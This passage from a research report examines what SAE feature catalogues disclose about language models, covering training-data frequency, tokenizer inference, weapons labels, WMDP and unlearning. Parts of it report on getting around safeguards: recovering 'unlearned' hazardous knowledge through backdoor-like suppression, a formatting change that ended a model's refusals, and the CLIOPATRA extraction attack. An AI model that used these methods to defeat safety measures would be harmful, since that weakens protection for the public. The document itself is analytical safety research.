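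In four of the five models in that comparison, SAEs trained on either of two collections of ordinary web text shared slightly more features between seeds than SAEs trained on the model's own output. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know. Their experiment measures how stable features are, so it doesn't show which concepts gain or lose a feature when the SAE's training text changes.

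If the text a model generates resembles its training data, a catalogue based on that text could disclose more than one based on public text, even though the researcher never handles the training data. Whoever approves the export would need to know how the researcher obtained the SAE's text as well as what the records contain.

Nobody seems to have tested the reversed rule directly. A test would need an open model with public training data and two SAEs for it, with certain concepts common in the first SAE's training text and rare in the second's. If those concepts had features in the first SAE but not the second, the rule would mostly reveal the researcher's choice of text for the SAE.

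### Features for common word sequences

Frequency also produces features that have little to do with concepts. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a widely used SAE for GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

They note that some short word sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one, and that the model's activation at a token depends heavily on that token and the one or two before it. They argue that because SAE training minimizes the average error, it favors reconstructing the most common sequences very accurately, and many features end up serving this purpose. Consistent with this explanation, the SAE's error was lower for common tokens than for rare ones.

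A long run of features for fixed phrases is evidence that those phrases are common in the training data, which is usually obvious. Comparing the number of features on two subjects can also mislead, because a subject with many fixed phrases, such as law, could have more features than an equally common subject that people write about more freely.

To free up features for more interesting content, Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector per token to the decoder. With *t* as the current token and w(t) as its vector, the reconstruction becomes

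x̂ = c + w(t) + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The table accounts for the token itself, so the features only have to account for its context. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token presented alone. The threshold rule might fail completely for them, since a very common word could lack a feature because the table already covers it. The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with a preliminary check on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the percentages may be quite different in a current model.

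### Activation density as a measure of frequency

Some catalogues include activation densities, which measure how often each feature is active in the text that the researcher ran through the model. If that text is the developer's own training data, the densities directly measure something the developer probably wants to keep secret, and no threshold rule is needed. If the text is a public web collection, the densities can be harmless, because anyone could have counted the words in it without a catalogue.

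A feature's density doesn't measure how often the concept in its label appears in the training data. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* says that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. A by-eye reading of a published graph suggests that under 10% of its activations are strong enough for the label to fit. If so, using the feature's density to estimate how often the bridge appears would give a figure at least ten times too high.

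The opposite error also occurs, when a feature stays inactive even though its concept is present. To measure this, a team at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens in all. This gave results for three of the four features they tried. The fourth was for the Golden Gate Bridge, which the snippets mentioned too rarely. For the other three, the team found some evidence that several features divide a broad topic between them, so the density of any one feature would not show how common the topic is. They were unsure whether this explains every case in which a feature stayed inactive.

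### A tested estimate from inside the model

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, came closest to testing an inference of this kind. They used facts that link a subject to an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For some relations, one linear map takes the model's representation of the subject, *s*, to its representation of the object, *o*, for nearly every pair:

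o ≈ W s + b

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. One test of the map is to edit the representation of one musician so that the model names another musician's instrument. The share of edits that work is the map's causality score.

In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together in that data. The score was nearly perfect for relations whose pairs occurred together at least about 1,000 times on average, no matter when in training they reached that number. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo. These results didn't depend on an SAE, so they are good evidence that frequency in the model's own data affects how it represents facts.

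A thousand occurrences in OLMo's two trillion training tokens is one in two billion, more than 150 times rarer than the threshold of the 34M Claude dictionary. The comparison is loose because the OLMo figure counts pairs of names, while the Claude threshold is for single names, which are more common. Still, it fits the London example, in which models have well-formed knowledge of things that are far too rare in the training data for a dictionary to have features for them.

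The team then trained a regression that used the quality of the maps to estimate how often the object's name appeared in the training data. On relations it had not seen, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. A version that used only the model's accuracy and confidence in its answers did little better than guessing.

The regression gave mixed results when fitted on one model and applied to another. Estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. With the models swapped, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual errors could be enormous, as these estimates for GPT-J show.

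| Fact used for the estimate | Name | Estimated count | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2-fold |
| Prince William's mother | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | about 5-fold |
| Prince Harry's mother | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207-fold |
| Arcturus is in Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346-fold |

The two estimates for Princess Diana differ by a factor of more than 40 because the researchers asked about a different son for each. The method also needs access to the model's internal computation, which an enclave researcher has but a catalogue reader doesn't. A catalogue offers far cruder evidence, so estimates from it are unlikely to be more accurate.

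### What tokenizers gave away

Researchers have learned about secret training data from a seemingly harmless component before. Developers often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) showed that a tokenizer can be used to infer the mix of languages and code in its training text with high precision.

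Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is an ordered list of merges. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon and a line break, which suggests that the text contained a lot of computer code.

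Each merge puts a limit on the possible mixtures, because the winning pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair at that step. If αᵢ is the share of category *i* in the text, and cᵢ(p) is how often pair *p* occurs in a sample of that category, then for the winning pair *m*

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Suppose the training text contains only English and code. Per 10,000 characters, English has 300 occurrences of "t" followed by "h" and no semicolons followed by line breaks, while code has 50 and 200. If the semicolon pair merges first and α is the share of English, then 200(1 − α) ≥ 300α + 50(1 − α), so English is at most a third of the text. Thousands of such limits together leave only a narrow range of possible mixtures. Because the samples never match the real text exactly, Hayase and colleagues looked for the mixture that violates the limits least.

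In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of ten languages, the method's typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to nearly two points when the samples came from Wikipedia instead of the web text the tokenizers were trained on. Different kinds of English text were harder to tell apart than languages, with errors of a little over one point.

The method estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that non-English text made up 39% for GPT-4o's. For the tokenizer of the first Claude models, it estimated 58% code, 39% English and 4% other languages. Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's tokenizer, so the same attack isn't possible on it. A feature catalogue could reveal part of that tokenizer if its example passages show activity token by token, because they would then show where the tokenizer splits words, though not the order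 of its merges.

A tokenizer may be trained on different text from its model, and the same is true of an SAE. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training text for Meta's first LLaMA model, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate collection with a larger share of books.

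Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, tried to estimate how often single phrases appear in training data, rather than only its broad mixture. Tokens for common strings tend to have low ID numbers, so they fitted a curve relating a token's ID number to its frequency in several public collections. They were interested in GPT-4o because 47% of its Chinese tokens with more than two characters came from gambling, pornography and similar junk. On mC4, a public multilingual web collection, they estimated that such content made up 3.1% of the Chinese text, when the true figure was 2.1%.

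Researchers estimated that pages mentioning one Japanese adult film performer make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, though they acknowledge that they cannot check this. When they added that share of such pages to a public text collection and trained a new tokenizer on it, the performer's name got token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, 185,946. Their claim that the name is 2.6 times as frequent as a common word for "hello" is doubtful. The name and the greeting have almost equal token numbers, so the frequencies estimated from them must be almost equal too. Most of the 2.6-fold difference seems to come from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

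Tokenizers reveal a lot about their training data because the order of their merges is an exact record of a simple, public procedure. The feature numbers in a catalogue are usually arbitrary, so they provide no such record. SAEs whose training prioritizes low-numbered features may be an exception, since their numbering could indicate how common a concept is.

### Phrases in the gpt-oss embeddings

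A tokenizer alone can't show whether the model was also trained on the junk phrases in the tokenizer's vocabulary. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model with public weights and largely the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5, made it possible to check. In September 2025, one researcher measured the length of each token's embedding, the vector that gpt-oss stores for that token.

About 936 tokens had very short vectors. Most were reserved markers and character fragments that had probably never occurred in training, so weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each training step, had pulled their vectors towards zero. The longest vectors for English tokens belonged to words such as "accordingly" and "code". Outside English, many of the longest belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult sites, and to words in Abkhaz and other less common languages.

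The researcher then asked several OpenAI models, four times each, to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and name their language. GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for a little over a third of the tokens. A model receives a token as a single unit and doesn't see its characters, so a correct translation suggests that the token occurred in training. The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained both gpt-oss and GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites.

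That conclusion is plausible for the tokens that GPT-5 translated reliably, but it leaves the source of the phrases largely unknown. Tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were more likely to be recognized, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Some of those results were spam, and others were lists of words for moderation software to block. OpenAI's data could therefore contain the phrases without containing any adult web pages. The correlation doesn't prove that the phrases came from GitHub either, because a phrase that is common there may also be common elsewhere.

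The vector lengths are weaker evidence than the translations. Many aspects of training affect them, and critics said only further experiments could separate their effects. The explanation of the short vectors assumes a particular form of weight decay and a model that doesn't share its embeddings with its output layer. It is also unclear why rare junk phrases should have longer vectors than ordinary words. GPT-5 failed on many of the tokens with long vectors, so length alone would have been a poor guide to what the model had learned.

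The vectors were useful mainly for choosing which few dozen of some 200,000 strings to ask the models about. A feature catalogue could also suggest what to ask a closed model, but these questions were informative because they used exact strings, which example passages contain and a label such as "phrases from gambling sites" doesn't.

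## Whether a label about weapons shows a dangerous capability

A feature for a dangerous subject mainly indicates that the subject was fairly common in the text used to build the dictionary. People who object to exporting the record usually have a more serious fear, that the model could help someone build a weapon. Even an accurate label could support any of four claims about the model, and a feature directly measures only the model's recognition of the subject.

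| Claim | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model's activity changes when a text is about the subject | Run text on the subject, and on related subjects, through the model |
| Knowledge | The model holds correct facts that the prompt does not contain | Ask questions with known answers |
| Ability | The model can combine those facts to get through a practical task | Set realistic tasks, or compare people who have the model with people who don't |
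| Willingness | The model does this for a user who asks | Send requests to the released version, with its safeguards on |

An email filter can recognize scams without being able to write one, and a student can know what nerve agents do to the body without knowing how to make them. A model may have an ability but refuse to use it, or answer willingly but incorrectly. To harm the public, a model must have the ability and be willing to use it, though willingness matters less if users can easily get around its refusals.

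### Weapons labels in a strong model and a weak one

Besides the feature for developing biological weapons, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for scam emails, insecure code and backdoors (hidden ways into a program). Another was active on a mixture of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The excerpts they printed for the biological-weapons feature are general statements, such as that biological agents can be very hard to detect. Public-health information contains very similar sentences, and a model could learn to recognize them without learning how to make a weapon.

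Anthropic's researchers thought it unsurprising that such features exist. They had already seen traces of all of them in models' behavior, especially after someone had bypassed the safeguards, and they expected varied training text to produce them. They were more interested in when the features activate. A catalogue made from web text can't show this, and the text used to build these dictionaries contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

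Some of the features affect what Claude writes, as well as responding to a subject. When the team raised the scam feature, Claude wrote a scam email that its training would normally have made it refuse to write. Raising the insecure-code feature made it write a program with a serious bug. Claude must therefore have been able to produce these things already. But scam emails and buggy programs require no scarce knowledge, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a weapons feature is connected to any useful expertise.

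A feature labelled with a dangerous topic can also help a model refuse harmful requests. When someone asked Claude how to make an illegal drug, it began to refuse, and the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was the general one for drugs, theft and violence. Someone who saw only that feature's label could easily mistake part of a refusal for a sign of danger.

Features in much weaker models also have labels about weapons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, could not guide anyone through a laboratory procedure. Yet Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features, lists a GPT-2 small feature labelled "references to chemical and biological agents", particularly in the context of weapons. The feature belongs to an SAE with 32,768 features and is active on 0.072% of tokens.

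That label, written by the language model GPT-4o mini, may make the feature sound too alarming. In the same record's list of tokens that the feature makes more likely, "warfare" comes first and "weapons" third, but "makeup", "reactions", "imbalance" and "engineering" are also near the top. All of these words commonly follow "chemical", so the feature may respond mostly to that word. A search for weapons in a catalogue of GPT-2 small's features would still return this feature.

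### How far a label should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much such a label is worth. Let C mean that a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and L that its catalogue has a label about biological weapons. Then

P(C | L) / P(not C | L) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(L | C) / P(L | not C)]

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 95% of models with the capability have the weapons label, as do 90% of models without it. Finding the label multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the reviewer's estimate from 10% to 10.5%.

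A narrow technical label could be much stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of capable models have a feature for some specialised laboratory problem, and 3% of other models do. Finding that label would raise the odds that a model is capable tenfold, from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, which is a probability of 53%. But if a quarter of all catalogues contained such a label by mistake, regardless of the model's capability, finding it would raise the probability only to 16%.

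| Label | Capable models with it | Other models with it | Estimate after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Narrow, no labelling errors | 30% | 3% | 53% |
| Narrow, with errors in a quarter of catalogues | 48% | 27% | 16% |

These percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, someone would have to catalogue many models the same way and test what each can do. GPT-2 small is a single case, but it suggests that the broad label belongs in the first row.

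Finding no broad label would change the estimate more, from 10% to about 5% on the same assumptions. In practice the drop should be smaller, because a search can easily miss a feature whose label uses other words. The reviewer would also normally start with better evidence, since developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a direct test should outweigh any label.

### What the WMDP benchmark measures

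The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

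A public exam on building weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover closely related knowledge, such as earlier research, neighbouring subjects and single components. The team withheld questions that experts considered too sensitive. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability, so random guessing scores about 25%.

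Li and colleagues take a low score on WMDP as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't regard a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Of the four claims, WMDP tests the one about knowledge but not the ones about ability and willingness.

Even as a measure of knowledge, the raw score is too high. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that one small Gemma model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 44%. When they put the four options in all 24 possible orders, the model was right every time on only 172 questions, or 13.5%. On the rest of the 560, it had either guessed or known the answer too weakly to keep choosing it when the order changed.

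### Turning biology features down

Farrell and colleagues used these reliably answered questions to test whether SAE features are related to stored facts. If they are, interfering with the right features should make the model answer biology questions wrongly without changing its other answers.

The team chose the features by how often they were active on two sets of text, not by their labels. They ran Wikipedia articles and biology papers related to the WMDP questions through the model, discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology papers.

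One case study tested a feature that was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. They then made the feature negative wherever it would have been active, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. At around −20, the model chose a wrong answer with more than 99% probability. Its predictions on ordinary web text hardly changed, and it did no worse on unrelated exam questions.

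The model now failed the question in 19 of the 24 orders. The choice of feature mattered, because features chosen at random from those active on the same question either had no effect or caused large side effects.

Switching the feature off had no effect, which fits poorly with the idea that a feature stores knowledge. If the fact had depended on this feature, setting the feature to zero should have been enough to remove the fact. Facts probably depend on many components at once. In experiments on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A fact links several concepts, but a catalogue lists concepts separately and does not record the links between them.

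Pushing a feature below zero might work simply by disrupting the model. The feature would then only detect biology, and any large disturbance at that moment would ruin the answer. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the detection the same but pushing in the direction of a randomly chosen feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the newer of their two models, this was much less effective than using the real feature, so the direction mattered. In the older model, the random direction worked just as well. Features therefore seem to be connected to stored knowledge in at least one model, but the evidence is mixed.

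When ten or twenty features were changed at once, the newer model failed a significant share of the questions it had reliably got right. Farrell and colleagues compared this method with RMU, a method from the WMDP project that retrains part of the model to disturb its activations on hazardous text. When both methods caused a similar loss of hazardous answers, the feature method did more harm to performance on unrelated exam questions but less to predictions on web text. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve considerably to compete.

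A few months later, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They compared text on hazardous biology with text on harmless biology instead of Wikipedia, which should pick out features for the hazard and not for biology as a whole. They also intervened only when a feature's activity exceeded a small threshold. In a version called Refusal Clamp, when any of ten selected features exceeded the threshold, they changed the activity of a single other feature, labelled as related to refusals.

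To combine forgetting and side effects in one number, they first computed how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), with a maximum of 1

The combined score is R for general subjects multiplied by (1 − R) for hazardous biology. A perfect method would score 1. Refusal Clamp kept 88% of the advantage in general subjects and 6.5% in hazardous biology, so it scored 0.88 × 0.935 = 0.82.

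| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Hazardous biology | General subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime (pushes the selected features) | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

Khoriaty and colleagues' method has only a tiny lead over RMU, and RMU did not damage performance in general subjects. They also acknowledge that they gave RMU Wikipedia text to preserve but gave their own method harmless biology, which slightly favours their method.

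Refusal Clamp is better evidence that features detect a subject than that the model stores knowledge of it. The method pushes the refusal feature below zero, which should, if anything, make refusals less likely. Instead, the model failed biology questions and produced gibberish under an automated attack. The selected features apparently detect the subject well enough, and the push then disrupts whatever the model was computing. Neither of these SAE methods changes the weights, so the knowledge remains in them.

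For someone reviewing an export, the labels of the effective features matter as much as their effects. A search for weapons terms would miss the feature in the case study, because its label would be about natural selection. Dangerous biology draws heavily on ordinary biology, so deleting the records with alarming labels would leave most of the relevant concepts in the catalogue. Anthropic has raised the same problem in connection with GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to particular capabilities. Some capabilities, it says, may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

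### Biology classifiers and extra biology text

Recognition is useful in itself for detecting dangerous requests. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using feature activity in Claude 3 Sonnet and a smaller model. They present the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

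The feature classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained directly on activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, and slightly worse on prompts written by people. They had a clearer advantage on translated and encoded prompts, where they scored 0.96 and the direct classifiers scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A very simple version of the classifier used only three features. One responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens, and the other two to practical problems of handling and spreading them. The classifier only requires Claude to recognize that a prompt raises such a problem, which Claude can do without knowing the solution. So although labels this specific would look worrying in a catalogue, they don't by themselves show that Claude has a dangerous capability.

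The classifiers also learned some irrelevant patterns. A feature for instructions about academic formatting strongly predicted that a prompt was harmless, because harmless prompts in the training data often contained such instructions. When the team added similar text to harmful prompts, both types of classifier rated almost all of them harmless. A feature can therefore be important to a safety system even if its label has nothing to do with safety.

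To get better biology features, Bricken and colleagues trained some SAEs on text with far more biology than usual, including one on a mix that was 90% biology. This makes sense for building a classifier, but it distorts a catalogue. Suppose biology is normally 1% of the text, and a term found only in biology texts occurs once in 100 million tokens. In the 90% mix, it would occur about once in 1.1 million. With 12 million alive features, the term's chance of having a feature would be about 11% in ordinary text and over 90% in the biology-heavy text, using the made-up curve from the discussion of training data. The catalogue could fill up with specialised biology labels even though the language model hasn't changed.

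The number of hazard labels is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how hard the researchers looked. A public catalogue from 2026 contains explanations and evaluations of 1,758 safety-related features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. Its makers searched specifically for such features, and a catalogue of an equally capable model made without that search could have far fewer.

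Neurons can also detect harmful text without an SAE. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models using each neuron's description, most activating passages and effect on the output. The selected neurons generally performed better than a search for keywords or similar wording, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Refusals and hazard features

Claims about a model's willingness to answer are the furthest from what labels measure, because willingness can change with the wording of a request while the catalogue stays the same. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a weekend hackathon project, compared small open models' answers to biology prompts with their feature activations at the time.

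The comparison uses five categories of features: biology, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging, and features that tend to accompany deception. The list *f* holds the measured activity in each category. A second list, *s*, describes the answer by how strongly judges rated it as a refusal, a compliant answer, a partial answer, a hedge or an evasion. A matrix T translates the description of the answer into the feature activity that one would expect with it. The divergence is

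D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

D is 0 if the measured and expected activity have the same pattern, and it grows as the patterns differ more. A model that refuses while its hazard features stay active should have a high D.

Gemma 2 2B refused 67 of 100 explicit prompts on subjects close to a biological hazard, and the hazard features were active in 39 of those refusals. DeLeeuw regards such refusals as shallow. They could equally be normal, since a model has to recognize a hazardous request to refuse it. In Claude, similarly, a general harm feature helped produce the word "cannot".

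The "refusal" features were even harder to interpret. They were active in compliant answers to 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts, so they may just detect biology. DeLeeuw had selected them statistically, by how differently they behaved on hazardous and harmless prompts, and many later turned out to have labels for general technical or governance vocabulary. The divergence score is also hard to interpret. It was higher for hazardous than for harmless prompts in the main test, but lower when DeLeeuw fitted T on prompts with a different framing.

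The observations of the models' answers are more reliable. A formatting change unrelated to the subject took Gemma 4 E2B from refusing 65 of 75 prompts to refusing none. Two other models refused more than 80% of harmless biology prompts. In a very small test, Gemma 2 refused some questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms but none of the questions close to a biological hazard, which suggests that its refusals depend partly on what is illegal or taboo. A list of features would not show any of this, and much of it would be hard to predict from one.

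### Knowledge that unlearning hides

How unlearning changes a model's weights determines whether its internals can show that dangerous knowledge remains when the developer believes it is gone.

Li and colleagues used a method called CUT, closely related to RMU. It starts by comparing the model's activations under a prompt describing a novice in some dangerous field with those under a prompt describing an expert. The difference is a vector *v*. CUT then trains the model to minimize

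loss = ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c v)‖² + α ‖h′(y) − h(y)‖²

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after unlearning, *x* is hazardous text and *y* is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first term moves the activations on hazardous text towards the novice's, and *c* determines how far. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text as they were, and α is its weight. On two open models, scores in the hazardous subjects fell almost to the level of guessing.

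| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations. These did only slightly better than chance, and an automated attack that had quickly succeeded on the original Yi model failed on the unlearned one. The team concluded that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge. CUT also removed a lot of harmless introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

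Later evidence contradicts this conclusion. Shone and Dunlap took publicly available models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and compared their neurons with those of the original models. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese-language press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures.

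In the usual multiple-choice test, the model picks a letter. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, without the letters. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked as most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Guessing would rank it first about a quarter of the time. Some right answers may rank first only because they sound more natural than the wrong ones, so this measure probably overstates knowledge a little.

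More convincing evidence comes from undoing parts of the unlearning. According to 凤凰网, each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several of the models, returning a few dozen to their original behaviour was enough to bring some suppressed answers back to first place. In models unlearned with CUT or another method, K-FADE, text about cybersecurity shifted the activations in one overall direction. Removing only that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This recovery suggests that CUT had not erased the facts.

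This is compatible with the poor results of Li and colleagues' classifiers, which read activations that CUT had already disturbed and so could not detect what the model would have computed otherwise. Earlier work had found signs of the same problem. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Arditi and Chughtai in which removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations recovered much of its knowledge. They also noticed that an RMU model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, which looks more like interference with its answers than ignorance.

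The neuron study found two main ways in which unlearning hides knowledge. In some models, cybersecurity text disrupts the computation, much as a secret signal triggers a backdoor. Most of the methods that look successful on the usual test seem to work this way. In other models, the right answer forms in the middle layers and the last layers suppress it. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with one method.

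Two other studies found hidden knowledge without examining neurons. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, 凤凰网 reports. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled study at Microsoft in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but did much worse when researchers changed the questions and chose prompts strategically. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

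Most of the neuron experiments needed the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, or at least the ability to change activations while the model ran. A researcher in an enclave could have both kinds of access, but a catalogue reader has neither, and the labels would be a poor substitute. If a model suppresses its knowledge whenever it recognizes cybersecurity text, its catalogue should still have labels about hacking, because the model still has to recognize that text. The same labels could easily remain if the model has lost the facts, because it still processes news and fiction about hacking. Finding such a label after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the unlearning failed.

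## How example passages and narrow features can expose memorized documents

If a catalogue's example passages come from private documents, it quotes those documents directly, whereas a label only describes text. This is true even if the model has memorized none of the documents. A catalogue can also point to a document without quoting it, when a feature is so narrow that its label names one document or person. Such a label does harm only if someone can then get the text out of the model.

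### How passages get into a record

Templeton and colleagues collected the passages that most strongly activated each Claude 3 Sonnet feature, and sampled others at random from equally wide bands of activation between zero and the maximum.

Picking the passages that activate a feature most strongly favours unusual text. An average feature in the 34M dictionary is active on about one token in 39,000, so it would be active about 256,000 times in ten billion tokens. The top twenty are fewer than one in 12,000 of those activations. A common sentence that activates the feature moderately could occur thousands of times and never appear in the record, while several of the twenty places could go to one odd page that mentions the subject in every line, such as a staff directory. Sampling from bands of activation strength has a milder form of the same bias, because strong activations are rare and each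 passage in the top band is therefore more likely to be selected. Nobody seems to have measured how often the selected passages come from one-off documents.

A catalogue can also reprint a large share of a small body of text. The ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues ran through Gemma 2 9B make 312,500 passages of 32 tokens, and about 110,000 features of their larger SAE were active on that text. A catalogue with five passages per feature would have room for 550,000. If passages were chosen at random, about 83% of the text would appear at least once. Real choices cluster on certain passages, so the share would be lower, but it could still be most of the text. A researcher who built such a catalogue from a hospital's notes or a company's emails would be exporting much of the collection in pieces.

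Privacy researchers have already found this problem in other kinds of explanation. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that methods which explain a model's output by showing the training examples behind it also show the user any sensitive fields those examples contain.

### Public text in place of training data

Anthropic avoided most of this risk by taking its published passages from public datasets instead of its internal data, so the passages can't reveal documents that only Anthropic holds. It also left out the books3 part of The Pile, to avoid reprinting text from a large collection of books, many of them in copyright. Readers can't conclude from a passage that Claude was trained on it, although the training data probably included much of the public web.

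The substitution also makes a label less likely to identify a private document. Suppose a model has a feature for one confidential manual. That feature may never activate on public text, so the researcher would count it as dead. If it activates weakly on similar public documents, its label might be "software manuals", which would not identify the confidential one.

Using public text for the example passages makes the catalogue less accurate. Templeton and colleagues warn that their public text contains none of the conversations used to fine-tune Claude, so it may not clearly show what features for such conversations do. More generally, labels lose the most accuracy for features that respond to text only the developer has, which may be the features an outside auditor most wants to examine.

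Public text can still contain personal data. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) notes that The Pile includes emails from the energy company Enron. A catalogue with passages from The Pile could reprint those emails. When Templeton and colleagues made Claude produce an error message by turning up a feature, the message contained a real person's name, which they removed before publication. People can check a few dozen examples by hand, but not millions of records.

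A researcher could also write the labels from private text and export only the labels. Clio is a similar system that uses language models to summarise private conversations and group the summaries. In an active attack on Clio, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) extracted private information from 39% of the targeted conversations. Feature labels combine many passages and are usually shorter, so they should leak less. But if a narrow feature's passages all come from one document, its label is effectively a summary of that document.

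### How many copies a document needs

The frequency threshold for Claude's dictionaries gives a rough idea of when a document might get its own feature. A 1,000-token document that appears once in a trillion tokens makes up a billionth of the text, so a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to include one for it. A hundred copies would raise the share to one in ten million, which is close to the threshold for the 34M dictionary, with its 12 million alive features. The last column of the table uses the made-up curve from the discussion of training data.

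| Copies in a trillion tokens | Share of the text | Alive features needed | Chance of a feature among 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | about 1 billion | 1% |
| 10 | one in 100 million | about 100 million | 11% |
| 100 | one in 10 million | about 10 million | 55% |
| 1,000 | one in a million | about 1 million | 92% |

The first row can't hold for documents in general. A trillion tokens could consist of a billion different documents of this length, and if 1.2% of them each had its own feature, they would use up all 12 million features. The true chance for a typical one-off document must be far lower.

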